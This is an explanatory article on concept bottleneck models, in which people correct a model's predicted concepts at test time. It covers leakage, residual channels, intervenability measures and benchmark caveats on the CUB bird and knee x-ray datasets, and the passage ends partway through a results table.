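# Test-Time Human Intervention on Predicted Concepts

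## Models that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a list of human-readable properties of its input, called concepts, and then computes its final answer from that list. A person can therefore change a concept while the model is in use and get a new answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a radiologist who uses such a model to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis. The model predicts a bone spur, but she sees on the x-ray that the supposed spur is an artifact in the image. She changes the value for "bone spur", and the model recomputes the grade.

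An ordinary image network has no named concepts for a user to correct. Its developers train it end to end, from pixels to a grade, so no number inside it has to correspond to a concept such as a bone spur. Around 2009, research groups recognised faces and animals with a two-step design, which predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from them. End-to-end networks soon overtook those systems, and using named concepts seemed to reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues re-examined whether it does, using modern networks.

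### The concept encoder and the label predictor

In a CBM, the concept encoder g maps an input x, such as an image, to k predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f then maps those values to a predicted label, ŷ = f(g(x)). The "bottleneck" is the small set of concept values passed from g to f. In the knee model, g reduces an x-ray of 512 by 512 pixels to ten numbers, and f predicts the label from only those ten.

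Koh and colleagues build a CBM out of an existing network by resizing one of its layers to k neurons and adding a loss term that pushes each neuron to match one concept. Training requires triples (x, c, y), where c holds the annotated concept values and y is the correct label. After training, the model needs no annotations because it predicts the concepts itself. Concept accuracy measures how well g(x) matches c, and task accuracy measures how well f(g(x)) matches y.

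Correcting a concept can change the label only if the label depends on the concepts. Many networks predict concepts on a side branch, as an extra training task, while a different branch predicts the label. Such a network can display "bone spur: present" next to its grade, but editing that prediction does not change the grade.

Koh and colleagues define three ways to train the two parts. In the table, L_C is the loss for wrong concepts and L_Y is the loss for a wrong label. Training sums both over all examples.

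| Scheme | What training minimises | What f receives during training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) for g; separately, L_Y(f(c), y) for f | The annotated concept values c |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) for g first; then, with g fixed, L_Y(f(g(x)), y) for f | The predictions of the finished g |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) for both at once | The predictions of g while g is still changing |

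The weight λ sets how heavily the joint scheme counts concept errors during training. As λ approaches zero, the concept term disappears and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network. As λ grows without limit, the joint scheme behaves like the sequential one. In the independent scheme, f trains on true concept values but receives g's imperfect predictions at test time, a mismatch that the other two schemes avoid. When a person replaces those predictions with true values, f receives the kind of input it trained on in the independent scheme but not in the other two, so the choice of scheme affects how well corrections work.

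### What form a concept takes

In the simplest CBM, each concept is a single number. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) distinguishes two versions. A hard CBM passes only zeros and ones to the label predictor f. Since g's predictions are usually uncertain, the hard model averages the label prediction over the possible concept vectors, weighting each by the probability that g assigns to it. A soft CBM passes the probabilities themselves to f, such as 0.8 for "black wings". Some models instead pass logits, the unbounded scores that a network computes before converting them to values between 0 and 1. Soft models tend to predict labels better, though this advantage is somewhat suspect.

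A concept can also be represented by a vector. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) computes two vectors for every concept from the input, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. A scoring function takes both vectors and outputs a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻. If the model sets p to 0.1 and an expert knows that the concept is present, she changes p to 1, and the mixture becomes c⁺. Because the vectors depend on the input, they can give the label predictor much more information than whether the concept is present.

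### Incomplete concept sets and leakage

A CBM restricted to true concept values can only be as good as its list of concepts. A set of concepts is complete if, once all their values are known, the input contains no more information about the label. Formally, I(Y; X | C) = 0, where Y is the label, X is the input, C is the set of concepts, and I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another.

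*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which three independent yes/no concepts determine the label, which is positive when at least two of them are true. If the third concept is left off the list, the other two still determine the label when they agree. When they disagree, which happens half the time, the label depends entirely on the missing concept, and a model can do no better than guess at random. Even perfect knowledge of the two listed concepts therefore gives at most 75 percent accuracy.

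How much a missing concept lowers accuracy depends on the task. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposes a completeness score, defined as the best above-chance accuracy obtainable from the concepts divided by the full model's above-chance accuracy. In one example, the label records whether an odd number of concepts is true, and leaving out a single concept lowers the score from 1 to 0 because the others give no information about the label. Havasi and colleagues object that a high score does not prove that the concepts contain everything relevant in the input, and they measure the share of information directly, as I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X).

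When a model's concept set is incomplete, a person correcting the model has no entry to change for a missing concept. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, trained CBMs to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. One version listed only the foot shapes that occurred in its training data, and 40 percent of the test robots had feet of some other shape. With every listed concept set to its true value, the model correctly classified 77 percent of these unfamiliar robots and 92 percent of the rest. For a second version, which used the concepts that defined the two types, the corresponding figures were 91 and 93 percent.

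Soft models can sometimes get around a gap in the list through leakage, which means that the representation of a concept carries information beyond the concept's true value. Mahinpei and colleagues show this with handwritten digits. They took a set of images with equal numbers of odd and even digits, removed every four and five, and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only two concepts. Both are false for every remaining image, so their true values cannot help tell odd from even, and accuracy should be 50 percent. They trained g on the concepts first, then trained f to predict odd or even from g's probabilities, and f reached 69 percent accuracy.

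This happened although the odd/even labels played no part in training g, because a predicted probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A digit that looks somewhat like a four gets a slightly higher score than one that looks nothing like it, and these small differences preserve information about the digit's shape. Joint training makes it even easier for the scores to carry label information, because g is then trained partly to help predict the label. In the three-concept task, a jointly trained CBM with only two of the concepts separated positive from negative cases almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the true values of the two concepts allow only 0.875. Rounding the scores to zero and one removes most of this extra information, but perhaps not all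 of it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about an image.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Task leakage occurs when a concept's representation carries more information about the label than the true concept does, or I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). Inter-concept leakage occurs when the representation carries more information about another concept than the true concept does, or I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). Most of the field has treated both as defects, partly because replacing a soft score with a 1 also erases any other information the score carried. Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that leakage is necessarily harmful.

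### Residual channels

A designer can add a residual channel, or side channel, to give the label predictor information that the named concepts miss. The prediction then becomes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is an extra representation of the input. The simplest residual channel adds some unlabelled neurons to the bottleneck. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a more cautious kind, in which the developer first trains and freezes the concept-based predictor, then fits a second predictor to the remaining errors. The developer can later switch off the second predictor to see how well the model predicts from the concepts alone.

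In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) describe an extreme case in which a side channel can make intervention useless. If the channel is a single neuron that encodes the label, the model can ignore its concepts completely, and changing them will then have no effect on the prediction. To measure how close a real model comes to this, Debot and Marra compare its predictions with and without input-specific information from the channel and count how often they agree. They also point out that a model may rely on the channel even when its concepts are complete. For example, if the label is true when exactly one of two concepts is true, the two concepts determine the label, but a linear label predictor cannot express that rule and needs information from the channel.

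A milder problem remains when the model does use its concepts. The channel may also hold information about the bone spur, which stays there when the radiologist deletes the spur from the list. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues address this in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) by modelling the concepts and the channel together, so that correcting one also shifts the other.

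### Two recurring datasets

Much of the evidence on correcting concepts comes from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph is labelled with 312 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models use CUB.

Researchers rarely use the raw attribute labels. A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, supplied each annotation, and workers could disagree about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. They then dropped attributes that applied to fewer than ten species, which left 112, and later papers mostly follow this procedure. The vote removes noise, but it also makes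 the benchmark easier than real life, because all birds of a species now share one list of attributes, whatever their age or sex, and the 112 true values identify the species perfectly. For this reason, Marcou and colleagues treat CUB as complete and cut the list to 22 attributes when they want an incomplete version.

The second dataset, usually called OAI, is closer to the radiologist's situation. It comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running observational study of knee osteoarthritis that the US National Institutes of Health runs with private industry, according to NIAMS's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* page. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each observation being one knee at one visit. The label is a severity grade from 0 to 3. The ten concepts describe bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space at different places in the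 knee. They are ordinal, meaning that they record degree and not just presence. Two patients with the same grade can have different concept values, which CUB in its usual form does not allow. Two radiologists graded each x-ray, and a third resolved important disagreements, but for eight of the ten concepts the value treated as true is a single reader's judgment.

On these two datasets, the bottleneck reduces accuracy less than one would expect from the history, at least before anyone corrects the predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues report that on OAI all three kinds of CBM had a slightly smaller typical error (0.42 to 0.44 grade points) than the same network without concept training (0.44). On CUB, the network without concept training got the species wrong 17.5 percent of the time, the joint CBM 19.9 percent, and the independent and sequential CBMs about 24 percent.

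### Why correct a concept and not the label

The case for asking a person about concepts instead of the final label is that concepts are often easier to judge. Koh and colleagues give the example of birds, where most people can see what colour a wing is but few can name the exact species out of 200. CUB is some evidence for this, since people without training in birds labelled its attributes. They disagreed over red and reddish-brown, though, so even these judgements are not always easy.

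The argument is weaker for knees, because anyone who can recognise a bone spur on an x-ray can probably also grade the knee, and radiologists use these same findings to arrive at the grade. A radiologist can still object to one finding and leave the weighing of all ten to the model. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a radiologist need not wait for a mistake and can tell the model about a bone spur before it has processed the image, which would be very hard to do by editing pixels.

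## What it means to intervene on a concept

To intervene on a CBM is to replace some of its predicted concept values and run the label predictor f again. The corrector, meaning whoever supplies the new values, picks a set S of concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, write the corrected vector as ĉ^(S), with entries

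ĉᵢ^(S) = cᵢ if concept i is in S, and ĉᵢ^(S) = ĉᵢ if it is not.

The model then recomputes the label as f(ĉ^(S)). It does not rerun the concept encoder g, so every concept outside S keeps its predicted value, even if it is closely related to a corrected one. In a model with a residual channel, the channel's output ψ(x) also stays the same, and the label becomes f(ĉ^(S), ψ(x)).

### A worked example

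Take an invented knee model with two concepts and the label predictor

P(severe) = sigmoid(2·spur + 3·narrowing − 2.5).

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability. Suppose g predicts 0.2 for the spur and 0.4 for narrowing of the joint space. The sum is 0.4 + 1.2 − 2.5 = −0.9, which gives a probability of 0.29, so the model grades the knee as not severe. A radiologist sees a spur on the x-ray and sets the spur's value to 1. The sum rises to 0.7 and the probability to 0.67, so the grade changes to severe. If she also finds narrowing and sets its value to 1, the probability rises to 0.92.

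The effect of a correction depends on the concept's weight in f and on how far the prediction was from the truth. Correcting the spur adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to the sum here, but would add only 0.2 if g had predicted 0.9. In this model, the amount a correction adds doesn't depend on the other concept's value. With a label predictor of several layers, like the one Koh and colleagues use for knees, the effect of one correction can depend on the others.

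### What the corrector writes into the model

A radiologist says "present" or "absent", but the number that replaces the prediction depends on what f receives.

| What f receives | Edit if the concept is present | Edit if it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| A probability, or a hard 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A logit | 95th percentile of that logit in training | 5th percentile |
| A mixture of two vectors | c⁺ | c⁻ |
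| A score in a vision-language model | Predicted score plus an offset | No change |

Intervening is easy when concepts are represented as probabilities or hard values. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the edit for hard concepts as directly inserting the true value. The graded knee concepts work the same way, because f receives the grades themselves and the corrector can enter the correct one.

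Intervening is harder when f takes logits as input. The sigmoid of a logit reaches 1 only at infinity, so no finite logit corresponds exactly to a concept value of 1. Logits of 2, 4 and 8 all mean that the concept is probably present, but f can produce a different output for each. For the bird task, Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present and to the 5th percentile if it is absent, a choice they call ad hoc.

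Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that an ordinary CBM gives no basis for choosing any particular value. It learns to predict the concept from the logit, but not which logits are likely when the concept is present. By Bayes' rule, that also depends on how common each logit is, which inverting the sigmoid ignores. They train their model to place each yes/no concept's representation near +3 or −3, and the corrector inserts one of those two numbers.

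Rare concepts show how arbitrary the percentile rule can be. Some attributes in the CUB list apply to as few as ten of the 200 species, or about 5 percent of the photographs. Even if g ranks the photographs perfectly for such an attribute, correcting it to "present" sets its logit to the 95th percentile, which is roughly the lowest logit of any bird that has the attribute.

One solution is to connect f to the probabilities instead of the logits. Koh and colleagues trained a joint CBM this way, and corrections worked better on it than on the logit version. Before any corrections, though, it misclassified 22.4 percent of the birds, compared with 19.9 percent for the logit version. They suspect that the sigmoid makes the network harder to train.

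In a concept embedding model, the vectors c⁺ and c⁻ depend on the image, so the same correction on two x-rays inserts two different vectors, whereas setting a scalar concept to 1 inserts the same value for every image. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that other information about the image therefore survives the edit, even after the corrector has set every concept.

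### Adding to a score instead of replacing it

Vision-language models compare images with text, and for some of them overwriting works badly. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a model that scores an image on a long list of phrases, scores each class name on the same phrases, and picks the class that matches best. The list has 4,751 phrases for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To intervene, they add s·δ to the score of every phrase labelled as present, where δ is the 90th percentile of the positive scores and s sets the strength.

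With an offset of s = 0.5, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.7 to 87.1 percent. Replacing all the scores with zeros and ones cut it to 49.4 percent. Shi and colleagues explain that replacement discards the strength of each score and treats every phrase that the automatic labelling missed as absent. Too large an offset also lowers accuracy, which fell to 77.3 percent with s = 2. When they shuffled which phrase each label referred to, accuracy was 81.1 percent, so raising arbitrary scores does not help.

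The gain may still overstate what a person could achieve by describing the picture. For the training data, Shi and colleagues ran an object detector that looked only for phrases on the list for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the labels contain information about the true class beyond what is visible in the picture. Deleting every phrase not on the true class's list, without using what the detector found, raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.9 to 86.5 percent. The shuffled control does not rule this explanation out, because shuffling also removes that information.

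The same model also allows a different kind of edit. It labelled one picture "barbershop" largely because of a high score for "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture showed no such sign. Shi and colleagues fixed the error by setting the class name's score for that phrase to zero, without changing the image's scores. This edit changes the rule for recognising barbershops and affects every later image if it stays in place, whereas an intervention in the usual sense changes the concept values of only one image.

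### Single concepts and groups

Many yes/no concepts belong to groups that each answer a single question. CUB, for example, has separate attributes for a red wing, a black wing and so on. Koh and colleagues set all the wing-colour attributes at once because they assume that a person asked about the wing would name its colour. Setting only "black wing" to 1 would leave any mistaken high score for "red wing" in the vector. This could realistically happen, since Almudévar and colleagues found in a small test with four mutually exclusive classes that separate yes/no predictors often gave near-certain scores to more than one class.

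The corrector also needs a rule for features the image does not show. On CUB, the corrected values come from a list for the whole species, so a simulated expert could report the colour of a hidden belly. To prevent this, Koh and colleagues set the attributes of hidden parts to zero.

"Ten corrections" can mean ten individual numbers or, when concepts are grouped, ten groups that together contain dozens of numbers. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that the benefit of intervening varies considerably with this choice. The number of useful corrections also depends on the model's structure. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, some concepts feed the label directly and others only feed other concepts, and the experiments avoid correcting both a parent concept and its child. On two tasks built from clothing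 images, this leaves at most six useful corrections on one and nine on the other.

### Changing an estimate is not changing the knee

In causal inference, an intervention changes something in the world, such as whether a patient takes a drug, whereas an intervention on a CBM changes a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues explain the difference with swelling. Suppose swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Making a healthy knee swell would not give the patient arthritis. But if the model predicts no swelling in a knee that is swollen, correcting that value can still improve the predicted grade, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis.

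The recomputed label is therefore not a forecast of treatment. In the invented knee model, setting the spur concept to 0 lowers the probability of severe arthritis from 0.29 to 0.21. The lower figure is the model's estimate for a knee in which the radiologist sees no spur, not a prediction of what would happen if a surgeon removed one.

A user can also change the picture, for example by erasing the spots from an animal's skin. Skirzyński and colleagues list this as a separate kind of intervention. After the edit, g has to run again on the altered picture, and its predictions for other concepts may change too, whereas correcting a concept changes only the chosen entries.

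### Corrections and "what if" questions

A person can intervene on a concept to correct the model, inserting the value they believe is true to get a better label. They can also intervene to ask a "what if" question, inserting a value that may well be false to find out how the model reaches its answers. For example, a radiologist who agrees that the joint space is narrow can still set narrowing to 0 to see whether the grade depends on it.

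*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al.) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak. A user changes the bird's size from medium to large and leaves the other concepts alone. If the label changes from crow to raven, the user has learned that size separates the two species in this model. Accuracy can't measure the success of this edit, because the photograph doesn't show the edited bird and there is no correct label to compare with the new one. The edit may also produce a combination of concepts that never occurred in training, in which case the new label reveals little about real birds.

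Both uses require the number in the model to represent the concept it is labeled with. Koh and colleagues suggest checking this by measuring concept accuracy on images held out from training. If the model predicts "bone spur" poorly, changing that number may not give the model information about a bone spur.

### Definitions of intervenability

Intervenability is the degree to which a model's task performance improves when someone corrects its concepts. Researchers usually show it with an intervention curve, which plots task accuracy (or error) against the number of corrected concepts. The curve starts at the model's unaided accuracy and ends at its accuracy with every listed concept set to its true value. Its shape in between depends on the order of the corrections. For knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used one fixed order, starting with the concepts whose correction had helped most on separate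 data. For birds, they used a random order, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the photograph.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn the idea into a single number, the expected reduction in loss:

E₍ₓ,c,y₎ E_c′∼π [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) − L_Y(f(c′), y) ].

Here c′ is the edited concept vector, and π is a probability distribution describing how the corrector chooses it. If the corrector picks concepts at random and sets them to their true values, the formula describes the standard experiment behind the curve. It also covers other rules for choosing concepts, and correctors who enter what they believe instead of the truth. Laguna and colleagues extend the formula to ordinary networks by editing hidden activations.

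In the invented knee model, suppose that the spur and the narrowing are both present, the knee is severe, and the loss is −ln P(severe). The loss is 1.24 before any correction, 0.40 after correcting only the spur, and 0.34 after correcting only the narrowing. If the corrector picks one of the two at random, the expected reduction in loss for this knee is 0.87. The model's intervenability under that rule is the average of this expected reduction over all knees.

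A model can score high on this measure and still predict worse than one that scores low. A model whose loss falls from 1.2 to 0.4 scores 0.8, while one whose loss falls from 0.3 to 0.1 scores only 0.2, even though the second predicts better both before and after correction. Laguna and colleagues warn that training a network only to raise this score may reduce its ordinary accuracy, so they also include the usual prediction loss.

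A stricter definition, which Verghese and colleagues take from earlier work, requires accuracy to rise steadily as the number of true values grows. They then state a condition of their own for individual corrections. Let R_S be the expected task loss after the corrector has set the concepts in S to their true values. For every set S and every concept i outside it, they require

R_(S∪{i}) ≤ R_S.

Replacing one more predicted concept with its true value must never raise the expected loss, whichever concepts have already been corrected. An intervention curve is weak evidence that a model meets this requirement. With ten knee concepts, each can be corrected after any subset of the other nine, which gives 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 comparisons, and a curve with one fixed order covers only ten of them. A curve averaged over random orders can improve at every step even though some corrections do harm. Laguna's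 number can also hide harmful corrections, because gains from other corrections offset the losses.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum level of accuracy instead of requiring accuracy to rise as concepts are corrected. Their "bounded intervenability" requires a corrected model to be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that knows only the corrected values, even on unusual inputs such as noisy images. On CUB, where the 112 true concept values identify the species, a fully corrected model would have to be right every time. A model's accuracy can rise steadily with corrections and still end well below that level, and a model that is very accurate from the start can meet the requirement without improving at all.

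For someone who will correct only two or three concepts, the condition on individual corrections seems most relevant. It is also by far the hardest to check, which is probably why most experiments report curves.

### Why concept accuracy is a different property

The model with the most accurate concepts does not necessarily benefit most from correction. If g always predicts the true values, there is nothing to correct, and intervenability is zero. Concept accuracy also describes only g, while the response to a correction depends on f. If the invented knee model gave the spur a weight of 0 instead of 2, its concept accuracy would stay the same, but correcting the spur would not change the prediction.

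Koh and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the label predictor f by replacing the three-layer f in their knee models with a single linear layer. In the independent and sequential models, this left the concept predictor g unchanged, so concept accuracy was identical, and task accuracy before correction was similar. But corrections helped the linear versions less, and they could not explain why.

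Comparisons between designs also suggest that models with similar concept accuracy can respond differently to corrections. *Concept Embedding Models* compares a hybrid CBM, which adds unlabelled neurons to the bottleneck, with other CBMs that have similar concept accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting the hybrid's concepts barely changed its task accuracy. *V-CEM* (2025) also reports similar concept accuracy across several models that responded quite differently to corrections on noisy images.

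### Responding to wrong values

A model that responds strongly to correct concept values may not respond strongly to wrong ones. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, measured both responses by plotting one curve for correct edits and another for deliberately wrong ones. They compared an ordinary CBM, a concept embedding model, and a CBM with an extra training term that groups related features inside the network. On CUB, all three had concept accuracy between 90.6 and 91.5 percent. The CBM with the extra term gained almost as much from correct edits as the ordinary CBM, and the embedding model gained less. When every edit was wrong, the CBM with the extra term lost more accuracy than the embedding model. Each curve comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

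Huang and colleagues regard a strong response to both correct and wrong edits as a good sign, because it suggests that the label depends on the concepts. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues consider it an advantage that their model tolerates a few wrong edits, since experts make mistakes. Neither interpretation is sufficient by itself. The hybrid CBM also withstands wrong edits, but only because it hardly responds to any edit.

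The responses to correct and wrong edits can differ in size even within one model. Suppose a spur is present and the invented knee model predicts 0.2 for it. The correct edit raises the probability of severe arthritis from 0.29 to 0.67, while the wrong edit lowers it only to 0.21. If the model had instead predicted 0.9, the probability would start at 0.62, and the same edits would still move it to 0.67 and 0.21, so the wrong edit would make the larger change. In the bird models that Huang and colleagues tested, about nine in ten concept predictions were already right, so a wrong edit could usually change the answer far more than a correct one.

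## How much accuracy corrections recover

The first measurements of how much corrections help used an oracle, a simulated corrector that always supplies the value annotated in the dataset. Koh and colleagues found that setting two of the ten knee x-ray concepts to their annotated values cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 grade points. With all ten set, the independently trained model had the lowest error, although its error was slightly higher than the other models' before any corrections.

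On CUB, a dataset of bird images, accuracy rose substantially only after the oracle had corrected several groups of concepts. Shin and colleagues later found that an oracle has to correct 11 of the 28 groups to halve the error when it picks them in random order, and fewer when it picks them in a better order.

Most of the true values for the knees are one radiologist's judgments, so Koh and colleagues took their result as a hint that a single radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They said that showing this would require careful studies with people.

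Knee models with a linear label predictor gained less from corrections. A mismatch between predicted and true concept values can't fully explain this, because the independent model trains on true values and its linear version also gained less. Perhaps the effect of one knee finding on the grade depends on the others. A linear label predictor would then misgrade some knees even if the concepts were accurate, and errors in the predicted concepts could hide this flaw until someone corrects them. This explanation would fit the results, but Koh and colleagues did not test it.

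### What sets the ceiling

Once the oracle has set every concept, a CBM without a residual channel no longer uses the image at all. It computes f(c), and the best that any f can do is to pick the most likely label given c. Its accuracy is then

E_c [ max_y P(y | c) ].

This ceiling is below 100 percent whenever the true concepts leave some doubt about the label. Verghese and colleagues write this condition as H(Y | C) > 0, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A model can also fall short of the ceiling because f has learned the relation between concepts and labels imperfectly. Few users will correct every concept, since a list can contain hundreds.

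Shin and colleagues used artificial data to study the limit on how much accuracy corrections can recover, which let them change one property of the data at a time. They created 100 classes, gave each its own list of 100 yes/no concept values, and computed each input as a random linear mixture of those values plus noise. The classes came in pairs that differed in only two concepts.

Noise in the input makes the concepts harder to predict, so the model starts with a higher error and needs more corrections. At a moderate noise level (0.5), two corrections halved the error, while at an extreme level (2.0), halving it took 17. With very little noise (0.1), the model made almost no errors to begin with. Noise does not affect the ceiling, because it does not change how well the true concepts predict the class.

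Missing concepts limit how much accuracy corrections can recover. When Shin and colleagues removed half of the concepts from the model's list, an error of about 13 percent remained after the oracle had corrected all the others. The way they built the data implies an error close to this, about 12 percent, because the two concepts that separate a pair of classes are both missing about a quarter of the time, and the model then has to guess between the two classes.

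Accuracy also falls when members of one class have different concept values, as black and white swans do. Shin and colleagues simulated this by flipping each value with some probability, which raised the error before and after correction.

Real datasets can differ in all of these ways at once, so their results differ too. Correcting every concept reduced the error on CUB to zero. On SkinCon, a set of 3,230 skin images that Shin and colleagues used to separate benign from malignant conditions, about 29 percent error remained. That figure averages the error rates of the two classes, so random guessing would give 50 percent error. Each class covers many different diseases, and the model used only 22 concepts, so missing concepts and concept values that vary within a class probably both contribute to the remaining error.

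### Corrections that give away the species

The perfect score on CUB depends on how Koh and colleagues prepared the labels. They used a majority vote to assign the same labels to every bird of a species, so the oracle's corrections give the colours listed for the species rather than those visible in the photograph. Each correction is therefore also evidence against every species with a different label. In principle, eight well-chosen yes/no answers can identify one species among 200.

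*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the voted labels with what the annotators had recorded for each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82 percent of the values, and on about 84 percent when the annotators were certain.

The CBMs that Koh and colleagues trained matched the voted labels on about 97 percent of the values, far more often than the people who had looked at the photographs did. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can get well above 82 percent only by using cues to the species and filling in that species' typical attributes. A person who corrected such a model from the photograph alone would often overwrite a value that the benchmark counts as right.

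Without the vote, the highest achievable accuracy is also much lower. Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to identify the species from each photograph's own annotations, and the best reached 37.5 percent. A CBM whose concepts have all been replaced by these annotations receives no other input, so it can hardly do much better. The researchers do not regard this as a strict limit for image models, since the annotations are noisy and a photograph shows more than yes/no labels can record.

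That may explain what happened when Shin and colleagues repeated the bird experiment without majority voting. Correcting concepts at random, or starting with those the model was least certain about, did not reduce the error. They also tried starting with the concepts the model had most wrong, which is impossible in practice. This reduced the error at first, but the error began to rise after about ten corrections.

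Skirzyński and colleagues got a better result on a smaller version of the task, which used the first 25 species and all 312 attributes as annotated for each photograph. Accuracy rose from 39.6 to 70.6 percent when every concept was correct, but only to 42.5 percent with up to ten corrections. These figures come from a single training run. The two experiments suggest that a few corrections raise accuracy much less on CUB than the usual curves imply.

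Shin and colleagues also object that majority voting is unfair to unusual members of a class. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. With voted labels, the model tends to recognise a white-bellied tern only if it predicts that the belly is black. Correcting the belly to white, as an honest observer would, can make the model name the wrong species. To get the benefit the benchmark reports, the corrector would have to enter the majority's colour, which requires already knowing the species.

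They also give an example involving people, which they admit is somewhat exaggerated. Suppose a model predicts people's occupations from photographs, race is one of its concepts, and most physicians in the data are white. After a majority vote, the model could recognise an Asian physician only by first predicting that the person is white.

Koh and colleagues called their bird results "still optimistic", partly because they had assumed that experts make no mistakes. Simulated corrections with annotated values are still a standard test. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses them to compare its models with hard CBMs. The hard CBMs start with much lower accuracy and reach high accuracy only after a large fraction of the concepts have been corrected.

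A test is even harder to defend when the correction comes straight from the true class. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with written captions. One model describes the image without naming its class, and a second model predicts the class from the description. To simulate a human intervention, the researchers add the top-ranked phrase for the image's true class to the caption and run the second model again. They do this whether or not the image shows what the phrase describes.

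Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points on three datasets, for example from 41.7 to 55.5 percent on CUB. Cagliyan and colleagues measured these gains only on the 20 classes with the most errors, which had the most room to improve. They had also ranked the phrases by how much deleting each one from a caption lowered the class's score. The result shows that the classifier responds to phrases it associates with a class, but it doesn't show how much a person would help by describing the picture.

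The knee data have a milder version of this problem. For eight of the ten concepts, the Osteoarthritis Initiative graded only participants who showed definite osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and Koh and colleagues entered zero for everyone else. A "true" zero for a bone spur can therefore mean that the patient never showed definite osteoarthritis in either knee at any visit, which a radiologist can't tell from a single x-ray. It is unclear how much of the gain on knees comes from this.

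Derm7pt seems to offer a fairer test. It is a set of magnified skin images in which clinicians annotated seven findings. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on it to detect melanoma. The model's accuracy rose from 69.0 percent to 72.5 percent with at most one correction per image and to 83.8 percent with up to five.

### A benchmark with a known rule

On real data, nobody knows exactly how the concepts determine the label, so it is difficult to tell whether a disappointing result is the fault of the model or of the list. Skirzyński and colleagues avoid this problem with their fictional robots, which come in two types called Glorps and Drents. There are 7,680 robots, which differ in nine body parts, and the chance that a robot is a Glorp is

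P(Glorp) = sigmoid(4.2 · (6n + 8·pointy − 3·knees − 2·elbows − 16.5)).

Here n counts how many of five features the robot has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. The other terms stand for pointy feet, knees and elbows, and each is 1 if the robot has that feature and 0 otherwise. Someone who knew all these features could classify 99 percent of the robots correctly.

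The version with the right concepts lists seven of the eight features, leaving out the elbows. For about 16 percent of the robots, the two types are then almost equally likely, so the rule implies a maximum accuracy of about 93 percent. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, too small for the CBM to detect knees better than chance. The low resolution simulates an expert who has a sharper picture than the model.

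Skirzyński and colleagues compared the standard CBM with a concept embedding model (CEM), ProbCBM and ECBM. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. ECBM, an energy-based model, predicts the label from the image until someone corrects a concept, and from the concepts afterwards. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten training runs, with a corrector who makes no mistakes. The black box, an ordinary end-to-end network, reached 88 percent.

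| Model | Right concepts: no corrections | At most one | All | Discovered concepts: no corrections | At most one | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
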